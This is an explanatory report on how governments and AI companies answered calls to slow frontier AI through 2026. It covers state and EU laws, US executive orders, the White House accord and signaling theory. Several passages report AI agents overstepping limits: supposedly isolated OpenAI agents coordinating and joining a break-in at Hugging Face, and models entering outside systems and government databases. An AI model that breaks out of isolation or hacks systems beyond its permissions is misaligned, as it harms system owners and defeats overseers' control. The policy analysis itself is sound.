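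The legislature passed the bill that August. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Musk supported it, and Anthropic judged after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He argued that it singled out the largest models even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might give people a false sense of security. The veto left the bill at level 1 instead of level 4.

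Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended more transparency. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The law requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It also bars them from punishing employees who report dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The law took effect in January 2026. It is level 3 because no state official can use it to delay a model.

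New York followed much the same course in a single bill. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Gov. Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this prohibition, cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and brought the rest of the bill close to California's law. The law takes effect in January 2027. Both states kept the disclosure duties but dropped the limit on release, which suggests that industry opposition affected how strict the laws were more than whether they passed.

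Congress nearly blocked both laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI rules for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove that provision. Sen. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed the removal, said the provision could let large technology companies go on exploiting children, artists and conservatives. The vote created no new duty, so it has no level of its own, but it allowed states to reach level 3. That December, Trump renewed the effort to block state AI laws by ordering the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

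### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before the letter. The proposal sorted AI by its use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict conditions for "high-risk" ones, such as hiring. General-purpose models did not fit this design, because the same model can both write poems and screen job applicants.

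The final law, in force since August 2024, has a separate chapter on such models. All developers of these models must document how the models work and summarize the training data. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must normally also test for large-scale risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover and can restrict a model or have it taken off the market. The chapter is therefore mostly level 3, with a level 4 power that the Commission could use only from August 2026.

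The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, delayed other parts of the Act. It moved the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original deadlines were August 2026 and August 2027. The delayed rules date from the 2021 proposal. The amendment did not delay the testing duties for the most powerful models, the part of the Act closest to the letter's concerns.

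| Measure | Level | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 2 | Still voluntary |
| Executive Order 14110 | 3 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Summit declarations | 0 | No duties |
| Seoul company pledges, 2024 | 2 | Still voluntary |
| California SB 1047 | 1 | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 3 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 3 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
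| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3, with some level 4 powers | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | 4, but not aimed at frontier models | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |

### What moved the officials

The best testimony to the letter's influence comes from European lawmakers. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) working on the AI Act wrote that they "took note" of the letter and shared some of its concerns, but rejected its more alarmist statements. They promised rules for foundation models within the Act and called for a global summit. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two lead negotiators, told reporters that the letter was "unnecessarily alarmist" but "another signal" that the issue needed serious political attention, according to Fox News.

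Tudorache's word "another" matters because the members said the sudden public access to powerful AI had made them rethink the Act. The two lead negotiators had circulated draft duties for general-purpose AI in mid-March, about a week before the letter. The letter can't have given them the idea, though it may have helped them persuade colleagues.

*Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) does not mention the letter in its account of the order. Officials in Washington talked about other things. Reed said Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software turn three seconds of someone's voice into an entire fake conversation. Reed also recalled watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with Biden in which the villain is a rogue AI. Biden believed the government had acted too late on social media, and labor and civil rights groups were pressing him to address harms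 AI was already causing.

Politico reported that Reed's views hardened in the spring of 2023 after he met Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that Reed had helped set up. Harris had also signed the letter, and Fortune (2023) reported that he was among the experts Biden met in San Francisco that June. He plainly influenced the White House, but he had access to Reed that most of the letter's 30,000 signatories lacked, and he would have had it without the letter.

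The British change of direction is harder to explain. Concern in the UK about catastrophic risk goes back to around 2012, yet the government had settled on a light-touch approach by 2022, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*. Within about a year it was hosting a summit on the dangers of frontier AI. The letter came out in between, but so did ChatGPT and GPT-4. Sunak also met the heads of three AI companies in May 2023, and TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) opens its account of the institute with that meeting. Hogarth's appointment is better evidence that people who wanted a slowdown had gained influence, although the government gave him a research budget and no power to slow AI development.

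Companies also asked for some rules while resisting others. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the most powerful models should require a license, while OpenAI was lobbying in Brussels for lighter treatment under the AI Act. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the Act's binding duties for foundation models with codes of conduct to protect European developers. Such lobbying helps explain why so many measures went no further than disclosure.

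The most likely common cause seems to be ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which alarmed both the people who wrote the letter and the officials who later acted. Some regulation would almost certainly have followed without the letter, but the letter probably brought some decisions forward and directed more of the attention to frontier models. Aguirre told Axios that China's approval process for chatbots proved that governments could slow releases if they wanted to. That process is a level 4 rule, and Beijing adopted it largely to control what chatbots say.

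### After the superintelligence statement

No government adopted the prohibition that the October 2025 statement called for. Two weeks after the statement, OpenAI published recommendations agreeing that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them. This conceded little, since the statement also called for a ban on developing them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act two months after the statement, but the legislature had already passed the bill in June.

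In December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians backed binding rules for the most powerful AI, but the group ControlAI had begun that campaign before the statement. The clearest trace of the statement in a legislative text is still the quotation in Sanders's data center bill, so its documented effect is at level 1.

### Institutions without a slowdown

The pause letter's organizers argue that they started a debate governments had been avoiding. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists congressional hearings, a stronger draft of the AI Act and emergency White House meetings among the developments since the letter. In it, Stuart Russell joked that humanity had finally come back to the office and read an email from aliens announcing their arrival.

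Later events support this view better than those first six months did. The British institute still tests frontier models, and developers have legal duties in California and the EU that did not exist in March 2023. ChatGPT alone might have led to rules on deepfakes, cheating and discrimination, but California seems less likely to have required plans for catastrophic risk if campaigners had not spent two years talking about it and one of their organizations had not sponsored the earlier bill.

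The opposite view is that the calls did not slow AI development. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who signed the letter, complained six months later of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" and noted that no new laws had passed. Some have passed since, but there is no well-documented case of one delaying the training or release of a frontier model. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection, thought the letter had done harm. He told Axios that its authors were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. If so, the damage was not permanent, since more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a call of their own three years later.

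Critics of a pause see no harm in having gone without one. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) points out that AI has spread and improved since 2023 while "humans are still around" and American unemployment is only 4.3%. This is a fair objection to the letter's GPT-4 threshold, because the public has used far more capable models without the disaster its authors feared. The objection is weaker for later models, because several broke into outside computer systems in 2026, which GPT-4 could not have done.

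## What did governments do about the calls of 2026?

The US government responded to the calls of 2026 mainly with voluntary agreements. Congress passed no law to slow frontier AI or require tests before release. The strongest federal action of the year took two Anthropic models off the market for 19 days, but it came in June, before AI company staff and Anthropic's chief executive made their appeals. On September 29, six companies signed a safety accord at the White House, and the same day one senator stopped a bill that would have created enforceable rules.

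| Date in 2026 | Event | Binding? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Executive order on early government access to frontier models | No | 2 |
| June 12 to July 1 | Export controls force Anthropic to withdraw two models | Yes, for 19 days | 4 |
| September 23 | Sanders and Casar unveil a ban on superintelligence | No, not passed | 1 |
| September 29 | White House accord with six companies | No | 2 |
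| September 29 | Sen. Mark Warner seeks to pass a bill for an AI Safety Board | No, blocked | 1 |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | Not unless a court rules | None yet |
| Early December | AI developers sign the Dumfries House Principles in Britain | No | 2 |

### Early access to new models

In early May the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for the Trump administration, which had put speed first to beat China.

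Trump was due to sign an executive order that month, but he postponed the ceremony because he worried that the policy could weaken America's lead in technology, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He signed a version on June 2, less than two weeks later. Concern about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release, prompted the order, according to *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*, an AFP report in The Peninsula (2026).

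Under the order, developers can let officials examine their strongest models for national security risks for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The law firm Skadden nevertheless advised developers to prepare for a classified benchmarking process and to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the access period. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) also suggested that the scheme could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. The scheme could delay a release by a month if a company waits until its model is ready before giving officials access, but it causes no delay if they examine the model while the company finishes its own tests.

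The administration did not present the order as a change of direction. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), listed removing Biden's AI policies among Trump's achievements and credited their removal with "unleashing a new era of innovation".

### The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Export controls restrict what companies may sell or transfer to foreigners, and in AI the US government had mostly used them to keep advanced chips from China. Violations carry heavy penalties, so Anthropic could not simply decline.

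OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), concluded that the country now had a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the use of export controls on Anthropic an "implicit threat" to every future frontier model and said the program was voluntary "in name only". It saw a risk of executive overreach and noted that Trump had campaigned against Biden's much milder order.

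The withdrawal showed that the US government could already hold back a frontier model without a new law. That power is useful to anyone who wants a slowdown, but an improvised order is a poor way to carry one out. It is harder for developers to plan around than a published standard, and it may apply to one company but not to a rival with an equally capable model. Officials can also reverse it as quickly as they imposed it.

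### The summer's incidents and the unpublished framework

The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July, was the first of several incidents that put AI agents in the news. Agents are models that carry out tasks by themselves, such as running programs or using websites. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had entered outside systems during tests. By late September, reports of models hacking into government databases were becoming common.

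On August 4, a week after the staff statement, White House officials met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to discuss how the government would review models before release. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) linked the meeting to the incidents. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish the framework and that only a select group of companies would know the details. The administration was still refusing to release information in early November, according to The Information.

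It makes sense to keep some of this secret, since a detailed test for hacking ability could help an attacker. But because the whole framework is unpublished, outsiders can't tell which models it covers, what counts as a bad result, what happens after one, or whether the framework has delayed a release.

### The White House accord of September 29

On September 29, six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their ban, Trump invited AI executives to lunch at the White House with House Speaker Mike Johnson and Cabinet members.

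Johnson told reporters that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel", but he did not commit to any legislation. Asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they’re outstanding people" (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

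The companies had agreed to a one-page document, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the executives had drafted the principles themselves. He signed it with Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Jeff Bezos of Amazon was at the lunch, but Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) does not name him as a signatory.

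The accord makes every company responsible for the safety of its own technology and sets out four layers of checks that each should implement:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
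3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other three groups and oversees them.

The checks respond closely to the summer's break-ins, but none of them limits how fast a company may train or release models. The outside audits resemble the first step of Amodei's plan, which would give evaluators ongoing access to each company. The accord leaves out his proposed limits on the rate of progress, and none of its four layers helps build the international tools the staff statement requested.

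Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord's four layers don't provide for mutual policing. Each company monitors itself, chooses its own auditor and reports to its own board, so a rival has no right to inspect anything. The accord has no penalty and no enforcer, though according to its text, "over time, it may make sense" to turn the steps into laws or regulations.

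The signatories and their host disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as the solution and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed a path towards self-regulation as "in many ways a positive step", but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. People who distrust regulators more than companies can reasonably prefer an accord that the industry can revise as it learns.

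Trump also signed an executive order that day requiring federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. This may complicate the argument about a ban, because campaigners use almost the same word for systems far beyond today's ordinary products.

### How one senator stopped Warner's bill

While the executives were in Washington, Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill so new that it had no number. It would create an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls for developers. Developers of frontier models would have to:

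- give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before releasing it
- put safety plans in place
- report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security

The bill would turn the June order's voluntary access period of up to 30 days into a compulsory one of at least 45 days. The access and reporting duties would be level 3 on the scale of outcomes. The standards could reach level 4 if the board were able to hold back a model that failed them.

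Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate skip its usual steps. Normally a committee considers a bill, the majority leader schedules it, and opponents can keep debate going unless 60 senators vote to end it. Under unanimous consent, a senator asks for the bill to pass immediately, and the presiding officer asks whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the bill passes without a recorded vote. A single objection ends the request, and the objector doesn't have to give a reason.

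Sen. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. That ended the request but not the bill. Warner could still take the bill through the normal process, but it would probably have gone to Cruz's own committee.

Minority senators often make requests they expect to fail, to force someone in the majority to object in public. The defeat therefore shows very little about how many senators supported Warner's bill. He told the Senate that he had "not talked to a single member on either side" who thought Congress didn't need to act, but there was no vote to test this.

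Some Republicans did want action. Josh Hawley of Missouri argued in The Washington Post that day for mandatory national security tests before release, and planned a bill on AI companies' liability. Thom Tillis of North Carolina preferred to start with self-regulation, perhaps with a certificate like those for quality management. Cruz was working on a bill about catastrophic risk with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked a bill from John Kennedy of Louisiana, a fellow Republican.

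In the House, *The Frontier Act*, published by Rep. Trahan's office, instead defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. By that standard, a model with a small chance of causing a disaster could pass if it were useful enough. The Statement on Superintelligence would not allow this, since it asks for scientific agreement that development is safe before it goes ahead. The House definition is more flexible, but applying it would require estimating the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

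The Sanders-Casar bill was further from passing than any of these. Congress had not passed it by early December, and it will lapse if it has not passed by the time the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. Sponsors could reintroduce it, but it would have to start the process again.

### Why officials refused, and the replies

Competition with China was the reason officials gave most often. Cruz described AI as an economic and ideological race, and for two years he and the administration had treated that race as more important than regulation. This is a strong objection to the Sanders-Casar bill, which would stop American developers but not Chinese ones. It is a weaker objection to Warner's bill, because the administration had already accepted that a model might wait 30 days for government tests, and had itself cut customers off from a leading American developer's best models for 19 days.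 The disagreement with Warner was therefore more about compulsion and a somewhat longer wait than about whether the country could accept any delay.

Trump also made an economic argument, vowing on the day of the accord not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to matter more than the Industrial Revolution. Sen. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, replied that the prospect of such wealth was a reason not to rely on promises. He asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" (first sales of shares to the public) would restrain themselves when they could raise their value instead. Basu reported that Anthropic, in its leaked prospectus, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Sam Altman, however, said that OpenAI would delay its own IPO until it could "make confident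 safety decisions", which suggests that companies don't always give in to financial pressure.

A third argument was that companies already have enough to lose. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," Trump said. But on the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people at the company saw the danger, and executives did not listen despite the risk to its reputation. The accord's board committee could help if the directors are willing to overrule management.

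Cruz raised more specific objections to Warner's text. He thought it gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". His worry had some basis after the improvised withdrawal of Anthropic's models, because the bill would have given the same department permanent powers. He also said Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". Senators had been given little chance to study the unnumbered bill, but the accord that Johnson praised was also the work of a small group, a few executives and officials.

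Finally, Cruz wanted any federal law to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", which in practice means preemption, a federal rule that stops states from making their own. Preemption could weaken some existing duties. Warner's bill would allow 30 days for most incident reports, while California's SB 53 usually allows 15. A federal law that copied Warner's deadlines and overrode California's would give companies twice as long to report most incidents.

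### From October to early December

On October 4, Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. A group with such senior members could have influence across the government. But the accord gave nobody outside the companies the job of checking that they kept it, and creating the group did not by itself change that.

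Anthropic tried to influence Congress more directly. On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating there. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported three complaints about it:

- Outside evaluators would not need a license.
- The government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
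- The bill would override some state laws.

Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Whether or not Anthropic intended it, the draft came close to what Cruz had asked for in September, because it let judges decide and overrode some state laws. That could make it easier to pass. It would also put a level 4 power into law, which neither the June order nor the accord did. But the word "imminent" could make that power hard to use. A model that might help somebody build a weapon a year from now may be dangerous without posing an imminent risk, and it could already be public by the time the risk is imminent.

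California instead sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The suit will help test the common argument against new AI laws that existing law already makes companies pay for the harm they cause. If California wins, other developers will have a financial reason to contain their agents better, and some may spend longer doing so. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and appeals can last for years while companies release several more generations of models.

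In Britain, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that signed another set of promises, the ten Dumfries House Principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that the talks began two months earlier, after King Charles invited participants to Dumfries House in Scotland, and that the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on British-American relations, drafted the text. The king has no power to regulate, so the principles put no more legal pressure on developers than the White House accord does.

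### What the industry's money bought

It is hard to show that political spending caused any of these outcomes. The super PACs' $250 million came from crypto as well as AI interests, and in competitive races it mostly went to candidates who lost. The AI industry also funded both sides. Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, the main super PAC network against strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports regulation, and its CEO, Amodei, then signed the same accord as Brockman.

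Researchers usually look for the influence of money by comparing donations with votes, but Warner's bill failed on an objection to unanimous consent, so there are no votes to compare. Cruz had favored preemption and light regulation for years, so a donor who agreed with him may have been rewarding his views rather than changing them. The executives' access is easier to document. They wrote the principles, had lunch with the president and the speaker, and left with an agreement that imposed no legal duty.

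### What a Democratic Congress could change

Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that by early October industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress, despite their warm welcome at the White House. Democrats won control in November and take over in January 2027. They will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor, so Cruz will no longer be able to hold up a bill like Warner's in his committee. Schatz had wanted the Senate to take up AI safety between the election and January, but Congress had passed nothing by early December.

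A majority can give a bill a hearing and a vote, but can't easily make it law. Supporters will still need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding him takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, which means winning over many Republicans. Hawley's position suggests a few would support compulsory testing. There is much less sign of Republican support for a pause.

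Congress has more leverage when it attaches a measure to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defense bill. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal the law that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. Congress overrode the veto by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Members of both parties wanted the bill for reasons unrelated to the internet, and the same kind of support could help a rule on testing AI models if it were attached to a defense bill.

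Committees can act without the president's signature. They can call executives to testify under oath about whether their companies have carried out the accord's four layers of checks. They can also subpoena the unpublished testing framework, though the administration could fight that in court.

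## How can a token gesture be told from real restraint?

Restraint is real if it makes AI development or release slower or narrower than it would otherwise have been. Observers have to compare what a company did with what it would have done anyway, which only the company knows with any confidence. Social scientists have studied versions of this problem since the 1960s. Their theories and the record of the American chemical industry suggest seven questions to ask about any promise to slow down.

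### Symbolic politics and decoupling

The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that governments often give the public reassurance and give organized interests what they want. People who worry about monopolies, for example, get a law with a stern name and an agency to enforce it. They assume the problem is being dealt with and stop paying attention, but the companies the agency oversees keep watching, and over the years they obtain lenient enforcement or favorable rules. Nobody has to plan this, and the politicians may sincerely believe in the law. If Edelman was right, public approval when a law is signed is poor evidence that anything will change. A better test is who has gained money, freedom or power a year or two later.

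In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described a similar gap inside organizations. Organizations adopt policies, departments and job titles partly because outsiders expect a respectable organization to have them. When these would get in the way of daily work, managers keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. An AI company could set up a safety committee that meets every month but never changes a release date. Its members might be sincere, and the company could truthfully tell reporters that the committee exists. Better evidence of real restraint would be a decision that the committee changed.

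### Costly signals

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used hiring to show how an honest claim can be told from an empty one. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, and every applicant claims to be able. If less able people find it harder to earn a degree, the degree can identify the able applicants even if it taught them nothing useful, because the others wouldn't have thought it worth the effort.

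By the same reasoning, a pledge distinguishes sincere actors from insincere ones if it requires giving up more than an insincere actor would gain by making it, but less than a sincere actor would gain. Everybody will make a pledge that falls below this range, but if the sacrifice is above it, nobody will, and observers can't tell from a company's silence how much it cares.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways national leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by doing something expensive up front, such as mobilizing troops. Or they can tie their hands, so that they will be penalized later if they don't follow through, for example by voters. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the second idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who used game theory in the 1950s to explain how the United States could make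 its threats to fight for its global interests believable.

Sinking costs reveals what somebody wants, while tying hands changes what that person will do later. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, wrote that scholars had often confused these two functions before Fearon separated them, and they are easy to confuse in AI as well. Anthropic's $20 million donation to a group that supports regulation was a sunk cost. It is fairly good evidence that the company wants some kind of regulation, but Anthropic can still train its next model as fast as it likes. A contract under which it would forfeit $20 million for releasing a model early would cost it nothing if it waited, but would give it a direct financial reason to wait.

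Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this work to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. They used Fearon's two mechanisms and two more, installment costs and reducible costs, developed in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Examples in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only after breaking a promise | Public commitments to test models |
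| Sunk costs | In advance | Licensing and registration; large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, for as long as the commitment runs | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for the use of chips in data centers |
| Reducible costs | In advance, but the sender can recover some of the money | Research on models that people can interpret more easily |

The brief also discussed Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until a rival had released a similar product. A company that cared only about market share would have been reluctant to give up the chance to be first. Toner sat on the board of OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, when she helped write the brief, so her praise was more credible than the same words from an Anthropic investor.

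Amodei's promise to give outside evaluators ongoing access is closest to an installment cost, because Anthropic would have to keep spending staff time and risking an embarrassing report. The company has given up almost nothing on the first day, so the promise becomes more informative the longer it is kept.

### A six-week delay in numbers

Suppose that two imaginary companies, Prudent and Hasty, each have a model ready to release. Every week of delay costs either company $50 million in lost sales. An extra week of testing is worth $30 million to Prudent, which worries about accidents, and only $5 million to Hasty. A company that the public regards as responsible gains a further $200 million in total from customers, recruits and friendlier regulators. If *w* is the number of weeks, the net gain from a voluntary delay, in millions of dollars, is:

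- Prudent: 200 + 30*w* − 50*w* = 200 − 20*w*
- Hasty: 200 + 5*w* − 50*w* = 200 − 45*w*

Hasty loses money on any delay longer than about four and a half weeks, but Prudent still comes out ahead if the delay is shorter than ten weeks. Observers can therefore identify Prudent by a delay that falls between the two limits.

| Announced delay | Prudent's net gain | Hasty's net gain | Who announces it |
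|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | $140 million | $65 million | Both |
| 6 weeks | $80 million | −$70 million | Prudent only |
| 12 weeks | −$40 million | −$340 million | Neither |
| 6 weeks, 4 of them unavoidable | $160 million | $110 million | Both |
| 6 weeks, all unavoidable | $200 million | $200 million | Both |

The last two rows show what happens if the companies were going to be late anyway, perhaps because a shipment of chips had not arrived. If all six weeks were unavoidable, the announcement costs the companies nothing and both gain goodwill. If four were unavoidable, each company gives up only two weeks of sales, and Hasty still profits. Prudent would have to announce a delay of about nine weeks to show that it cared about safety. An outsider who doesn't know about the chips will see the same six-week delay in every case and may wrongly credit Hasty with restraint.

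OpenAI's six months without training GPT-5 in 2023 may have been a free delay of this kind.

Public goodwill can produce real delays. Without it, even Prudent would release on time, because a week of testing is worth less to it than a week of sales. But if the reward for looking responsible doubled to $400 million, Hasty would profit from any delay of less than about nine weeks, so a six-week delay would no longer distinguish Prudent from Hasty. The more governments and customers reward the appearance of caution, the more a gesture has to cost to show real restraint.

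A company can also tie its hands by making a promise that it would be penalized for breaking. Suppose that each company can promise a six-week delay in advance and collect the $200 million immediately. If there is no penalty, Hasty will make the promise, release without the delay and keep the money. A fine of $1 million, the most that California can charge for one violation of SB 53, would still leave Hasty $199 million ahead. A penalty above $200 million would make the false promise unprofitable. Hasty would also lose money by keeping its word, so it would promise nothing. Prudent would make the promise and keep it, so it would never pay the penalty.

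### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Responsible Care, a program of the American chemical industry, was easy to join and expelled nobody. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade group, created it in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies, and the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

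The association's members had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to set up procedures but let them choose their own targets. King and Lenox (2000) pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress each year and the chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke membership but had never done so for a failure to meet the requirements.

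King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the federal government's Toxic Release Inventory, in which factories report their emissions of hazardous chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and type of production, so that a small, dirty plant would not look better than a large, clean one.

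Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members, as were larger and better-known companies, which had more to lose from the industry's bad name. Members did not cut pollution faster than non-members. In two of the statistical models, members improved more slowly. That difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about claiming that the program did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

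Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in the same period, so a chemical company could truthfully say that it had joined Responsible Care and that its emissions had fallen. Only the comparison with non-members showed that the program didn't explain the fall. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, and King and Lenox suggested that the program may have helped by drawing public attention to non-members. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, making them look dirtier.

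In *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) discusses three general problems with industry self-regulation programs. Poor performers have the most reason to join, because membership makes them look like everyone else. Members can reduce their efforts after joining. And companies that make no effort still benefit from the industry's improved reputation. All three problems could apply to AI, since an accident at one developer would damage the others' reputations.

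King and Lenox's comparison with nuclear power suggests that outside enforcement was missing. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The institute twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which made its own inspection and in one case shut a plant down. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can both investigate and punish. They also noted that antitrust law often prevents competitors from punishing one another. This is one reason Amodei's plan for common limits on AI progress needs government support.

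By October 2002, the chemical industry had replaced the program's old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security program with outside verification, according to the industry's reply in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King recalled that a federal report had credited the study with directly helping the program achieve its promise. A weak pledge can therefore improve, but in this case researchers first had to measure its weakness with data that companies were legally required to publish. AI developers don't publish comparable data about their training schedules.

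### Seven tests

The theories and the chemical industry's experience lead to seven tests of a promised limit on AI.

1. Does it change what would have happened? This follows from the worked example, in which an unavoidable delay was free to announce. Good evidence would be an earlier launch date, a canceled training run or customers who lost access.
2. Is the limited activity the one that matters? Chemical companies could meet a pollution code by saving paper. If the worry is that AI systems will build their own successors, a limit on selling a model does little, because the developer can still use it for research.
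3. Who can check? Without informed outsiders, good and bad performers look alike. The person checking needs access to the evidence, and should be able to publish an unwelcome result without losing the job.
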